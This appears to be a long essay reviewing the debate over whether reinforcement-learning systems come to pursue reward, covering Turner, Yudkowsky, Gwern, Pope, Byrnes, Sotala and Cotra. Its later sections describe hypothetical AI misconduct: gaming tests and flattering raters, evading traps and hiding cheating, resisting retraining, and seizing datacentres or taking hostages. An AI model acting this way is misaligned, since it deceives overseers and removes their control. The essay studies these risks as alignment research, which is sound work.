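Turner writes that many people expect very capable systems to be reward optimisers, and the main text gives only one example, the standard textbook. It defines reinforcement learning as learning "how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". An appendix adds two of the top search results for "reinforcement learning": a survey that describes the agent's job as finding a policy "that maximizes some long-run measure of reinforcement", and an article on learning in the brain that says "animals learn to choose actions to obtain rewards and avoid punishments".

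These sentences are weak evidence that their authors believed the definitional claim. The first two, like Bostrom's opening description of reinforcement learning, may only state the problem that engineers set. The third describes what learners come to do, but those learners are animals. Steven Byrnes had offered a more charitable explanation, that experts sometimes talk sloppily about agents planning to maximise reward. Turner considers this explanation but thinks that in many cases the experts really believe what they say.

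Several alignment researchers replied that their colleagues already understood the point. One of them, who had once made the mistake himself, thought Turner overestimated how common it was. He predicted that most reinforcement-learning researchers would give sensible answers if asked separately about the target of the learning algorithm and the target of the policy. In the same discussion, Turner cited a paper in which Richard Sutton and others proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, and complained that nobody in the field had objected to it. Turner later reread the paper and admitted misunderstanding part of it.

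Two people who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* said that the paper had already made the essay's basic point. Turner answered that the paper still calls reward an "objective", and that some people who called the point obvious kept making the mistake in their other reasoning. He later reread *Utility ≠ Reward* and was pleasantly surprised by how well it had handled the subject.

Still, some researchers did hold the view. Turner had, and so had Olli Järviniemi, a researcher who reviewed the essay and admitted to the same confusion. A more prominent case was Yoshua Bengio, one of the most influential researchers in machine learning. Turner questioned him after a talk at an alignment workshop and reported that Bengio was incredulous that anyone would disagree. Another reader suspected that Bengio had meant only that training searches for a policy that maximises reward, which is true.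 Turner was fairly sure Bengio meant that the trained policies themselves would try to maximise reward, even in situations unlike their training, because his next slide cited the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne about advanced agents interfering with their reward. Bengio later seemed to back down, though Turner found this hard to reconcile with the slides.

### What Yudkowsky's list says about reward

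Turner's essay doesn't mention Yudkowsky, who a month earlier had published MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence would kill everyone. Turner replied to the list on TurnTrout in January 2023, warning that Yudkowsky "does not deeply understand that reward is not the optimization target", but the list doesn't support that claim very well.

In point 16 of the list, Yudkowsky denies the definitional claim. He writes about a loss function, a number that training is meant to reduce, which plays the same role here as reward with the sign reversed. He says that training very hard on an exact loss function doesn't create a system that represents the function internally and keeps pursuing it in new circumstances. He thinks there are deep theoretical reasons to expect this, and he again uses human evolution as his example. Turner made much the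 same point in his essay the following month.

Point 18 is about what a reward signal can teach. If people generate the signal, a system can raise it by doing what they want, or by deceiving or replacing them. Yudkowsky writes that a powerful system strongly optimising the signal would kill us, "even if it ends up perfectly inner-aligned on that reward signal". The words "even if" mark the inner alignment as a supposition. Point 20 makes a similar supposition. Human raters make systematic errors, so a system that perfectly learned and maximised what they reward would kill them. Both points combine the optimality claim with an assumed motive, as Bostrom did in chapter 8.

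Point 19 comes closest to the view Turner objects to. Yudkowsky says there is no known way to use rewards or sensory inputs to make a system care about particular things in the world, such as people, rather than its own data. He adds that "insofar as the current paradigm works at all", it can align systems only with functions of their sense data and reward. Any such goal would be deadly in a powerful enough system, because the system could do best by killing everyone and keeping control of its reward button.

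This sounds as if engineers could make a system want reward if they liked, but couldn't make it want anything else. Turner replies that nobody knows how to make a system care about reward either. A trainer who wanted a robot to love button presses would have the same difficulty as one who wanted it to love clean rooms, since both can only press the button at the right moments and hope the robot comes to love the right thing. That is a good reply to the point as Yudkowsky phrased it, but Yudkowsky was describing the best that current methods could achieve in theory, and he had already said in point 16 that they don't achieve it. In the same passage, he allows that whatever goal a system accidentally acquires might concern the outside world, as people's goals partly do.

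Turner also quotes a remark Yudkowsky made elsewhere, that "killing the humans and taking control of a reward button will max reward". This is the optimality claim, and it is true if the system can reach the button. Yudkowsky adds that a loss function that captured exactly what we want would make alignment easier, but still not easy, because training on it doesn't reliably produce a system with that goal.

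The two therefore agree that training on a signal doesn't make the signal the system's goal. They disagree about whether it makes sense to ask for a signal that captures what people want. Turner thinks that asking for one treats reward as a utility function, when it is a tool for changing a network. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs might first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treats work, even though a list of what earned them would be a poor description of what the trainer wants. On this view, looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise is a waste of effort, because no trained system will maximise it.

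That conclusion goes too far. A commenter on Turner's original essay pointed out that rewarding a system for lying will tend to make it less honest, and that better rewards are one of the few ways developers can influence what a system becomes. Turner accepted this common-sense point but doubted that anyone could predict how a more sophisticated reward would change a network's motives. A similar version of Yudkowsky's worry about human raters still holds. If raters consistently prefer flattery, their ratings will strengthen whatever produces it, whether or not the system cares about ratings.

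In his reply to the list, Turner also quotes the summary table from *Superintelligence*, 14 months before criticizing it at greater length. He recommends warning new researchers about the book's confusions before suggesting they read it.

### Does AlphaZero want to win or to be rewarded?

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, thinks Turner's argument ignores the systems that matter most. Gwern's main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing board games. Its neural network picks out promising moves in a position and estimates how likely they are to lead to a win. Its search tries many continuations in a simulation of the game, using the actual result for those that reach the end and the network's estimate for those that stop earlier.

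Suppose the network scores the position after capturing a bishop at 0.7 and the position after a quiet move at 0.5. A search that stops there captures the bishop. A deeper search might find that the capture lets the opponent force a win, making it worth 0, and that the quiet move forces a win, making it worth 1. With unlimited time, the search would reach the end of every possible game, and the network's estimates would no longer affect its choice. Gwern therefore describes the network as a cache, a store of approximate answers that saves the search some work. Errors in the cache don't change the goal of the system as a whole, because more search corrects them.

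Gwern also cites how such programs play. When ahead, they give up pieces or territory to make the win safer, and when behind, they take big risks. Their reward depends only on who wins, not on the margin. A program that had learned to pursue captures for their own sake would play differently.

Turner replies that AlphaZero's search relies mainly on its network's learned evaluations, and that AlphaZero plays extremely well even without the search. So most of its skill must be in the network, which past rewards have shaped. Turner would accept that a system pursues reward if most of its skill came from searching directly for reward, as AIXI's does. But a search that reaches the end of every game is as unrealistic as a robot that tries every action in every situation, so it can't show what AlphaZero actually pursues.

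The disagreement is partly about the word "reward". Turner includes winning among the things AlphaZero might care about instead of reward. Gwern's evidence shows that AlphaZero pursues winning rather than capturing pieces, which Turner can accept. Neither can show that it pursues reward rather than winning, because the two always coincide in AlphaZero's simulated games.

A scoring bug like the one in the backgammon example could separate them. If the bug were in the simulator that AlphaZero uses for planning, a deep enough search would find and exploit it, as Gwern would predict, even if the program had never made the odd moves before. If the simulator were correct and the bug were in a separate program that computes the training reward, the search would not find it, and the network could learn to exploit it only after making the odd moves by chance in training. So whether a planner pursues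 the training reward depends on both how deeply it searches and whether its model of the world includes the process that computes the reward.

### A network that learns to follow reward

Gwern also argues that the essay's claim fails even when limited to model-free methods, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that pursues reward. Gwern's example is a game with two levers, one of which gives a reward. Turner has said that the essay analysed only model-free methods but that its lesson applies more widely.

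Suppose REINFORCE trains a simple network that receives no input to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. The network learns to choose left. If someone swaps the levers after training stops, the network keeps choosing left, even though that no longer brings reward. This illustrates Turner's argument, since reward built the habit but no longer affects the network's choices.

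The second network is recurrent, so it can carry information from one step to the next, and it receives its past rewards as input. REINFORCE trains it on many games in which the levers sometimes swap. After training, its weights no longer change. When the levers swap, it pulls the previously rewarded lever a few more times, gets no reward, and switches to the other.

The number of tries depends on how strong the evidence is. Suppose the good lever pays on 60% of pulls and the bad one never pays, and that before the run of failures there was a 2% chance that the levers had swapped. A failure is certain if they have swapped and has a 40% probability if they haven't, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. The odds start at about 0.02. After four failures they are about 0.8, and the old lever is still the better bet. After five they are about 2, and the other lever is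 better. A network that has learned to play the game well will act as if it were doing this calculation, although nobody programmed it to.

The update rule in the example is the same for both networks, but only one keeps track of where reward comes from. Turner's argument therefore can't rule out that policy-gradient training sometimes produces a network that acts on expected reward.

The example doesn't show that such networks are common. The recurrent network receives its rewards as input, and the lever that gives reward keeps changing, so no fixed habit would do well. The living-room robot never receives its reward, and its task stays the same. Getting reward is also the only task in the lever game, so the network can't pass or fail Turner's test. We don't know whether it would choose the reward over pulling the lever if it could have only one.

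### Researchers who want high reward

A reply posted in May 2023 accepts that a trained policy needn't maximise reward, but argues that the researchers who design the algorithms are trying to produce policies that do. They compare methods by how much reward the resulting policies earn, how efficiently they earn it, and in how many domains. Even if no particular update favours a policy that wants reward, researchers who keep the best methods over many years might end up with methods that produce one.

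The reply's example is Dreamer, a powerful general-purpose method whose developers wanted it to earn high reward in many kinds of environment. The writer predicted that a policy trained with Dreamer in the cheese maze would look more like a maximiser than the one Langosco and colleagues trained, since their method only had to be good enough to produce agents to study. Turner expressed interest in betting on this prediction.

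The prediction is testable, but a success would be weak evidence about reward, because the cheese and the points always went together, as the coin and the points did in CoinRun. Researchers, unlike an algorithm, can also reject a system for how it earned its reward. If they found that a robot had earned its record score by holding down the button, they would treat the run as a failure and fix the button. As long as they notice such things, they are selecting for high reward earned in ways they approve of.

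The same writer offers a thought experiment about a system that pursues a score without valuing it. Aliens capture a human and train them to complete sentences in an alien language. After each wrong answer, surgeons adjust the human's brain to make the right answer more likely. One day the aliens leave the answer key in view. The human copies from it, makes a few deliberate mistakes to avoid suspicion, and passes. The human doesn't care about the score and wants only to avoid surgery and escape. The aliens would see excellent results but learn nothing about the motive behind them. This fits Turner's claim that systems won't value reward for its own sake, but it also shows why developers can take only limited comfort from that claim.

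### Training on many tasks

In the essay, Turner raises the objection that best fits modern AI systems. Suppose a system learns to solve mazes, write sonnets and do a hundred other things. Training strengthens a computation that is useful for sonnets only when the system writes sonnets, but a computation that works out what will earn reward, and then does it, could be useful, and so strengthened, in every task.

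For example, a system might get 100 rewarded attempts at each of ten tasks. Training would strengthen each task-specific skill 100 times and a general tendency to look for reward up to 1,000 times. In the living room there was only one task, so wanting wrappers in the bin had no such disadvantage.

Turner replies that training on many tasks selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities, and that wanting reward is only one possible reason for doing them. A tendency to do whatever the user has asked would also be useful in all 1,000 attempts. This is correct, so variety alone doesn't favour wanting reward. The two tendencies lead to different behaviour when the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for. If the tests for a coding task accept a cheat, a system that seeks reward will get more of it than one that follows the request, and training will favour the reward-seeking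 system. How often that happens depends on how good the graders are, which the essay doesn't discuss.

Another commenter questioned whether Turner could distinguish clearly enough between wanting reward for its own sake and wanting it as a means. The commenter argued that sufficiently intelligent systems will know a lot about their own training, and that one with some other goal may think about reward constantly to protect that goal. If training strengthens thoughts about reward as a means, the commenter saw no obvious reason why it couldn't also make reward an end, unless the two develop in very different ways. Turner agreed that such systems would think about reward, and replied that the essay's claim was only that reward doesn't *automatically* reinforce those thoughts. In response, Turner changed a sentence that had said reward doesn't "magically" reinforce them.

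Turner accepted that reward can be a system's goal. But he said he knew of no tight account of how training would produce a very intelligent system that mainly pursues reward, and he ended the essay by inviting the other side to offer one.

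## From 2007 to now: What evolution suggests about trained goals

Some people thought that selecting systems for high reward must produce systems that want reward. Turner's quickest reply was to cite humans as a counterexample. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, success in passing on one's genes, including the copies that relatives carry. It produced people who want food, sex and friends, and who use contraception to have sex without passing on their genes. By 2022, writers on AI had been making this comparison for fifteen years, and they still disagree about what it shows.

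### Taste buds and screwdrivers

Yudkowsky set out the idea in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). The title comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. They wrote that organisms carry out adaptations (traits that spread because they helped ancestors reproduce) and that it is a mistake to think of organisms as maximising fitness. Their reason, given in a longer extract in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, is that natural selection can't "see" an individual in a particular situation and adjust what it does there.

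Yudkowsky's main example is the taste for sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago these were scarce, and people who sought them out left more descendants. In rich countries they are now so plentiful that they do harm, but the taste for them hasn't changed. Yudkowsky says that nobody who set out to maximise their fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. According to the wiki, if taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

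He compares a taste bud to a screwdriver. The designer meant the screwdriver for driving screws, but that purpose exists only in the designer's mind. A cross-head screwdriver doesn't change shape to fit a slotted screw, and a child who finds it may use it as a chisel. In the same way, the trainer's reason for pressing the button is a fact about the trainer, so we have to study the robot to learn what it wants.

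Yudkowsky also mentions a complication that became important later. Taste buds affect behaviour indirectly, through reinforcement circuits in the brain that make people want more of what they have just eaten. So natural selection had built a second learner with its own reward signal.

### From Bostrom to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Bostrom used evolution for a different purpose in *Superintelligence*. Just before discussing reinforcement learning, he considered breeding digital minds by selection. As *Superintelligence 20* summarises the idea, evolution has already produced creatures with human values, so selecting programs for good values might not be too hard. Bostrom objected that the programmers may choose the wrong criterion, and a powerful search may then find a mind that meets the criterion as written but not their intentions. He didn't add that a mind can do well by a criterion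 without caring about it. That point would have undercut his claim a page later that a reinforcement learner's final goal is always reward.

Hubinger and colleagues drew that lesson in 2019, using evolution as their example of a process that produced minds whose goals differ from the criterion it selected for. They argued that simpler substitutes for the criterion come first, which fits the human case well. A baby who cared only about fitness would have to work out how a stubbed toe affects its chances of having descendants before it had a reason to avoid the pain.

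Yudkowsky wrote in point 16 of the list he published with MIRI in 2022 that people are the one known case of what happens when a process optimises hard for a simple, exact criterion. In a passage from the same year, which Steven Byrnes quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), his colleague Nate Soares wrote that our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, since they couldn't reason about fitness. When their descendants became able to, they still didn't eat for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. Soares predicted a "sharp left turn" in AI, when a system's abilities would suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour would not.

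Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), this time to argue that we can't predict what an AI will want even if we know how its developers trained it. In their example, aliens who studied human evolution might learn that our taste buds favour sources of chemical energy, and predict that our favourite food would be bear fat with honey and salt flakes. They wouldn't think of ice cream. According to *And it was surprisingly good*, whose writer made the dish and offered it to visitors, the aliens would not have been far wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose company works on automating jobs, complain that the book offers parables and analogies where it needs evidence.

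### What the comparison refutes

Evolution selected for fitness but didn't produce minds that want fitness, so a process that selects for something doesn't necessarily produce minds that want it. The definitional claim often assumes that it does. Anyone who thinks reinforcement learning is different from evolution has to explain why.

Yudkowsky and Soares are among the writers most worried about AI, partly because of this argument. If training an AI on a goal doesn't give it that goal, then developers can't make its goals good just by training it on good ones. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore expect disaster without believing that AI systems would want reward. Yudkowsky's colleagues Muehlhauser and Helm didn't apply this argument when they wrote, five years after his essay, that reward was the only goal of the reinforcement learners of the day.

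The optimality claim still holds, and a similar claim holds for fitness. Byrnes remarks that if people explicitly wanted fitness, they would bid their life savings for the privilege of being a sperm donor. A man could have far more children by donating sperm than by starting a family, so the fittest way of life available to him probably involves donating to many sperm banks, but natural selection has produced few men who live this way.

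The learned-motive claim could also still be true. Evolution is one case in which selection didn't produce a desire for what it selected for, so such a desire isn't guaranteed, but we can't infer from one case how often it will appear.

### Two ways to draw the comparison

So far this section has compared training to evolution. But people also learn during their lives, partly by reinforcement. If we compare training to that learning instead, the signal that corresponds to reward is inside the brain, and people do care about something close to it.

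| | Evolution as training | A lifetime of learning as training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genome | Connections between neurons |
| What corresponds to reward | Inclusive genetic fitness | The brain's reward signal |
| Do people want it? | Hardly anyone does | Most people care somewhat about pleasure, and addicts may care greatly |
| What this suggests about AI | It should not want reward | It may want reward to some degree |

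Quintin Pope argued for the second mapping in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a reply to a podcast interview. He describes three levels in any learning system. The top level is the instructions for how to learn, such as a person's genome or an AI's training code. The middle level is what the system has learned, stored in the connections between neurons or in a network's weights. The bottom level is the momentary activity that applies what was learned to the present situation. Training an AI changes the middle level directly, while evolution acts almost entirely on the top one.

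In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) roughly estimates how much a brain learns for each update evolution makes to the genome. Assuming two brain updates a second and a 20-year generation, each person's brain makes 2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20, or about 1.2 billion, updates per genome update. All that learning is lost when the person dies, except what they pass on through culture. A reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, calls part of this account misleading about evolutionary history, but that dispute is more about how fast abilities grow than about goals.

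Evolution therefore had to fix the reward circuits in advance, and each brain then learned from them. Pope compares this to getting a plane to a particular airport when you can influence only the shape of its fuselage at takeoff.

His account of ice cream follows from this. In the usual account, evolution trained people to want gazelle meat, and they went wrong when they reached a world with ice cream. Pope replies that people alive today were never trained in the ancestral world. Each of them is a new training run, with much the same code as their ancestors but different data. They eat ice cream, the sugar and fat trigger a reward, and they want more. Similarly, if one trainer pressed a robot's reward button when it collected wrappers, and another pressed an identical robot's button when it collected toys, we would expect the second robot to go on collecting toys.

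Pope concludes that the story's only lesson for AI developers is to avoid rewarding a system for doing bad things. He admits this isn't easy, because the reward often comes from a learned model, and nobody knows exactly what that model rewards.

### Ev comes back to look

Byrnes agrees with Pope that a lifetime of learning is a better match for training than evolution is. In Byrnes's version, the genome is like the code for training an agent to play Pac-Man, and an adult is like the trained agent. Evolution is at most like researchers trying out a few settings of that code. But Byrnes finds this less reassuring than Pope does, and explains why with a story that doesn't involve evolution.

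A demigod called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and chooses what it will reward. Injuries hurt, and sweet food is pleasant when they are hungry. She tests the design in Africa, where it works well, and then goes away until 2025. When she returns, people are taking hormonal contraceptives. Some take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them. Others stay indoors and play video games to satisfy the curiosity that was meant to make them explore their surroundings.

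Ev chose every reward herself and chose sensibly, but she couldn't foresee what people would want once they could remake their surroundings. Byrnes expects the developers of future AI to be surprised in the same way. This is a good answer to Pope's advice, because rewarding sweetness wasn't a mistake in a world of fruit and honey, so a rule against rewarding bad actions wouldn't have helped Ev. Byrnes grants that developers have tools she lacked, such as methods for inspecting a network and supervising it while it works, but doubts that testing before release can give high confidence.

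In the story, the surprise is about Ev's criterion instead of evolution's. The story leaves open whether the people she designed want their brain's reward signal, which is the part of the second mapping that bears on reward-seeking.

### Pleasure and addiction

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner calls people's interest in their own reward the strongest argument for reward-maximisation. This interest is evidence for the learned-motive claim because it comes from existing learners. How strongly it supports the claim depends on what people actually pursue.

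Byrnes argues against the extreme view by observing, "I don't want to do cocaine right now." A theory of reinforcement learning that predicts he does want to is wrong. Byrnes knows that cocaine would strongly activate the brain's reward system, so knowing where to find reward isn't enough to make someone want it.

Addicts have taken the drug, and the brain's reward has strengthened whatever led up to each dose. They resemble a robot that once rolled over its reward button by accident and has kept going back. This shows that reinforcement can build a powerful drive towards a direct source of reward, but it is less clear that the drive is *for* reward. An addict might want the drug, the feeling or relief from withdrawal, and it is hard to say that reward is the goal of someone who is desperate to quit but takes another dose.

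Over longer periods, Byrnes sees a drift towards reward. Ice cream, television, social media and fentanyl all act on innate drives more directly than anything our ancestors had. This drift doesn't require anyone to want reward, because companies try many products and people come back to the ones that reinforce them most. A developer might worry about something similar if many copies of an AI explored many ways of doing a task and training kept whatever scored best.

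The brain also learns by constantly predicting what the eyes will see next and correcting its errors, yet people seem not to want accurate predictions at all. Pope points out that nobody sits in a dark room to make those predictions perfect. He argues from this that a language model trained to predict text doesn't thereby want to predict text. Commenters persuaded him that he had overclaimed a little. The brain might reward something like predictability, and someone who keeps having bad experiences in unpredictable places may come to dislike those places for their own sake. But he still thinks people rarely care much about the accuracy of their vision.

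Over a lifetime, people therefore learn from at least two training signals, reward and errors in visual prediction, and they care much more about reward. Perhaps this is because they can feel the effect of reward, at least roughly, while errors in visual prediction mostly pass unnoticed. If so, a system would come to want its training signal more easily when it perceives the signal or something close to it. The living-room robot perceives neither the 1s nor anything like pleasure, though it might see the trainer's thumb.

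Human restraint may also be a poor guide to AI. Anyone who preferred pure pleasure to food and children would have left few descendants, so natural selection presumably shaped brains to resist the most direct routes to reward. The algorithms that train AI systems have not gone through this kind of selection. Developers discard systems that they catch cheating, but this does not remove systems that cheat undetected.

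### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala doubts the first premise of the argument from evolution. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Sotala imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. A single gene, with a pale and a dark version, affects the colour of the breeder's 100 moths. The breeder selects all 36 moths with two pale copies, 36 of the 48 with one of each, and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. Each breeding moth contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation. The pale version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, for a fitness of 45, and the dark version from 80 to 2,600, for a fitness of 32.5.

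The breeder is selecting for paleness, and the two numbers measure how strongly, so it would be odd to say that the breeder is selecting for fitness. The equations are the same when birds do the selecting by eating the moths they can see.

What natural selection favours also keeps changing. In England it favoured pale moths, then dark ones when soot blackened the cities, then pale ones again. In some bacteria, it favours making a poison and its antidote while rivals are vulnerable. Once all the survivors are immune, making either wastes energy, so selection favours losing both until rivals are vulnerable again. Sotala thinks natural selection gave people a mixture of desires, including desires to have sex, have children and make art, and that people mostly still have them.

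Limiting family size is not new either. Sotala cites an anthropologist's report that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children because they couldn't carry and feed them all. Only 22% of the adults in a 2022 study neither had children nor wanted them. Sotala takes all this as weak evidence that an AI trained consistently towards one thing would keep wanting it.

If fitness was never the target, evolution didn't select for one thing and produce another, so the counterexample seems to fail. A commenter replied that whichever moth colour spreads is the one that helps moths survive and reproduce, so it is more accurate to say that selection favours survival and reproduction than that it favours either colour. Similarly, when a Go program trains against improving opponents, different tactics work at different times, though the reward is always for winning. Sotala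 answered that the bacteria are more like a Go program that is rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again.

Sotala's account brings fitness closer to reward. In REINFORCE, reward measures how strongly an update favours the action just taken, and what earns the reward may change from task to task. Sotala says nearly the same about fitness. On this view, people want the particular things that selection favoured, and the robot would want the particular things that presses favoured, such as wrappers in bins. Neither has any special reason to want the measure itself, whether fitness or reward. Sotala's doubt weakens the argument from evolution that trained goals will be wildly unlike the intended ones, but it doesn't support the definitional claim.

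In the same exchange, Sotala accepted a modest form of the argument, that a goal may stop serving the original purpose of the process that created it when conditions change. Sotala rejected only the further claim that an AI's behaviour will by default become almost unrecognisable. The modest form is enough for the case against the definitional claim.

Others dispute whether people have failed by evolution's standard. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell argues that human intelligence enormously increased what evolution selects for. If intelligent species usually turned against their genes, he says, we should find traces of extinct ones, such as ruined cities built by the ancestors of elephants. Soares had argued the opposite in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the same dispute, objects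 that engineers routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get networks that do them.

These disputes are about how well humans have spread their genes, not whether they want to. Eight billion people may be an excellent result by that measure, but people can have large families without ever thinking about their genes.

### Does a counterexample need a shared mechanism?

Turner uses the comparison with evolution in two ways that look inconsistent. *Reward is not the optimization target* uses evolution to refute the inference from "selected for X" to "wants X". In the 2024 essay, Turner cites "ML training is like evolution" as an example of an analogy drawn without showing that the two processes share the relevant causes.

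Whether evolution and AI training need to share causes depends on whether the comparison is used to refute a general claim or to predict a new case. A whale refutes the claim that any animal that lives in the sea must have gills, however little whales have in common with herring. But if someone predicts that a newly discovered sea creature has lungs because whales do, we should ask whether the creature resembles a whale in the ways that matter.

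In 2022, Turner used evolution as a counterexample to the inference that a system will want what it was selected for, much as whales are a counterexample to the claim that all sea animals have gills. The inference has no premise about how the selection works, so a counterexample from any selection process can refute it. Turner also says that the inference would be too weak even if reinforcement learning did produce systems that want reward. The 2024 complaint was about predicting what AI training will do, so the two positions are consistent.

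A defender of the inference can add a premise, for example that training acts directly on what a network computes, whereas evolution doesn't act directly on what a brain computes. Evolution is then no longer a counterexample. But the CoinRun agent can serve as one instead, because training acted directly on its network and still didn't teach it to go for the coin.

Pope goes further than Turner. He sees no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI, even as an illustration, if we understand why humanity's abilities suddenly took off and the cause is absent from AI development. He imagines a car company run by insane clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Its cars sometimes explode, and other car makers can learn nothing from this. He takes the same view of people's indifference to reproductive fitness, which he thinks evolution's two-level process made easy to predict. In *Response to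 Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases.

Pope is right about prediction. To predict what AI training will probably produce, Yudkowsky and Soares need reasons to think it resembles evolution in the relevant way. They don't need such reasons to refute a general claim. If someone says that every car is safe as long as its builders want it to reach its destination, the clowns' cars are a good counterexample. Byrnes takes roughly this position. He accepts evolution as an existence proof but doubts that we can use it to predict how a particular learning algorithm will behave.

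Turner's positive account must also meet the standard of 2024. Turner thinks people avoid wireheading because they learned to care about other things through something like deep reinforcement learning, and uses the second mapping to predict that AI systems will be similar. Pope supports this prediction more fully than Turner does, arguing that the brain and the leading AI systems of 2023 both learned mostly by prediction, with a small amount of reinforcement to direct what they had learned. The resemblance is weaker for systems trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

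### What our ancestors didn't know

The most important difference between evolution and the training of a language model is that our ancestors had no concept of fitness. Biologists worked out inclusive fitness only in the 1960s. Pope argues that because no ancestral mind contained the concept, evolution could not select for brains that made it a goal. It would be an enormous coincidence if the reward circuits that worked well for our ancestors also made people value fitness once they learned about it.

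This explains people's indifference to fitness without assuming that selection tends to miss its target. The human case shows what happens when a mind can't represent the criterion that shapes it. The CoinRun agent couldn't represent its criterion either, since it saw only the pixels of a game. The two best-known counterexamples to the definitional claim are therefore weak evidence about a system that understands its own training.

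A language model has read about graders and reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so from the start, that training can strengthen any tendency to act on this knowledge. In Soares's story about apes, the drives were in place long before anyone understood what had selected them. His conclusion that understanding comes too late to change the drives therefore doesn't apply to a system that had the understanding first.

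Having the concept of reward doesn't necessarily make a model want it, as Byrnes's indifference to cocaine shows. A model that has only read about reward is in a similar position to someone who has only read about the drug. But training will go on to reward the model many thousands of times, and it may be thinking about the grader on some of those occasions.

Pope draws a hopeful conclusion from the same fact. A language model also learns what people value before its reinforcement learning begins, so training could attach its motives to those values instead. A model that has read about graders and about kindness has both concepts. Human evolution doesn't show which one training will strengthen, because none of our ancestors had a concept of fitness for selection to work on.

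## 2022 to 2023: Arguments that training could produce reward-seekers

Turner's essay ended by inviting the other side to explain how training would produce a very intelligent system that mainly pursues reward. Ajeya Cotra (2022) had offered something close to that explanation earlier the same month, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. Her argument starts from the fact that the people who give out reward make mistakes, and it doesn't depend on any particular definition of reinforcement learning.

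### Alex plays the training game

Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains one large network, Alex, to do scientific research at a computer. Alex receives an image of the screen and outputs keystrokes. Magma first trains it to predict what comes next in text and video, and then to imitate people at work. Then Magma trains it by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, such as proving theorems, writing software and giving business advice. Much of the reward comes from people's judgements of its work.

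The story makes three assumptions. The first is that Magma keeps building the most powerful model it can. The second is that this kind of training is enough to produce a model that can automate research and, if so inclined, defeat humanity. The third is that Magma takes only the obvious safety measures, which aim at good behaviour in everyday situations. Cotra doesn't present the first and third as predictions. She asks what would happen without a special effort to prevent a takeover, and concludes that a takeover would be more likely than not.

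During training, Alex comes to understand its own situation. Magma could hardly prevent this, since the raters want an assistant that knows what it is, and Alex's work includes programming and research on models like itself. Cotra compares Alex to a student in an English class who knows how the professor's politics affect grades.

Suppose a rater judges 1,000 of Alex's answers and holds a false belief that bears on 30 of them. An otherwise perfect Alex earns 970 rewards if it is always honest and 1,000 if it tells the rater what the rater already believes. In Cotra's example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s, and Alex does better by keeping quiet about the Earth orbiting the Sun. Raters may also be charmed, prefer quick fixes or overlook rare disasters. Cotra says Alex will learn to "play the training game", making its behaviour look as good as possible and knowingly disregarding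 what people intended whenever that earns more reward.

Alex could give those 30 answers without thinking about reward, because a habit of flattery would produce most of them. Cotra expects Alex to learn something more general because its training is so varied. A model trained on a narrow set of tasks can rely on rules that worked before, but when the tasks differ greatly, it gains more by working out what will earn reward on each one. She therefore thinks that varied training, which researchers often recommend as a cure for wrongly learned goals, could make the problem worse. Turner had considered a similar argument about training on many tasks, and replied that variety favours doing what the user asked just as much as seeking reward. In Cotra's version, the raters' mistakes give reward-seeking the advantage.

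Magma tries several remedies. It hires more thoughtful raters, and Alex learns what those raters get wrong. It sets traps, such as a fake opportunity to hack the website where raters enter their scores, and Alex learns to tell traps from real opportunities. For example, a security flaw is unlikely to be a trap if Alex can recognise it only through knowledge its trainers lack. If Magma catches Alex cheating and punishes it, Alex learns to avoid the kinds of cheating that people might discover later. At best, honesty could get as much reward as playing the training game, and only if Alex never saw a case in training where dishonesty would get more.

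Magma then puts hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex to work. Research speeds up until people can no longer follow it, so they have to base rewards on crude signs such as rising profits. At some point Alex can get more reward by taking control. If it wants a high number in Magma's records, it can seize the datacentre and edit them. If it wants certain people to enter high scores, it can take them hostage. If it wants people to believe that it is doing well, it can show them invented records. This is the optimality claim, and it follows from her assumptions about what Alex can do.

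### What Cotra does and doesn't claim about motives

Cotra thinks it very plausible that Alex won't be trying to maximise reward by this stage. It might instead have a mix of drives that training happened to strengthen, much as people want companionship and prestige. She still expects it to attempt a takeover, because it could satisfy almost any such drives better if people could no longer retrain it. Her conclusion about danger therefore holds even if Turner is right about reward.

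Turner asked in the comments why anyone should expect a system to value reward for its own sake. Cotra replied that she was agnostic about that, and that her claim was about behaviour. She expected training to favour models that try to figure out how to get the most reward, whatever their reason. They disagreed much less than it appears, because Cotra was predicting reward-seeking, which can be a means to some other end, while Turner's essay was about systems that would choose reward over everything the reward was given for.

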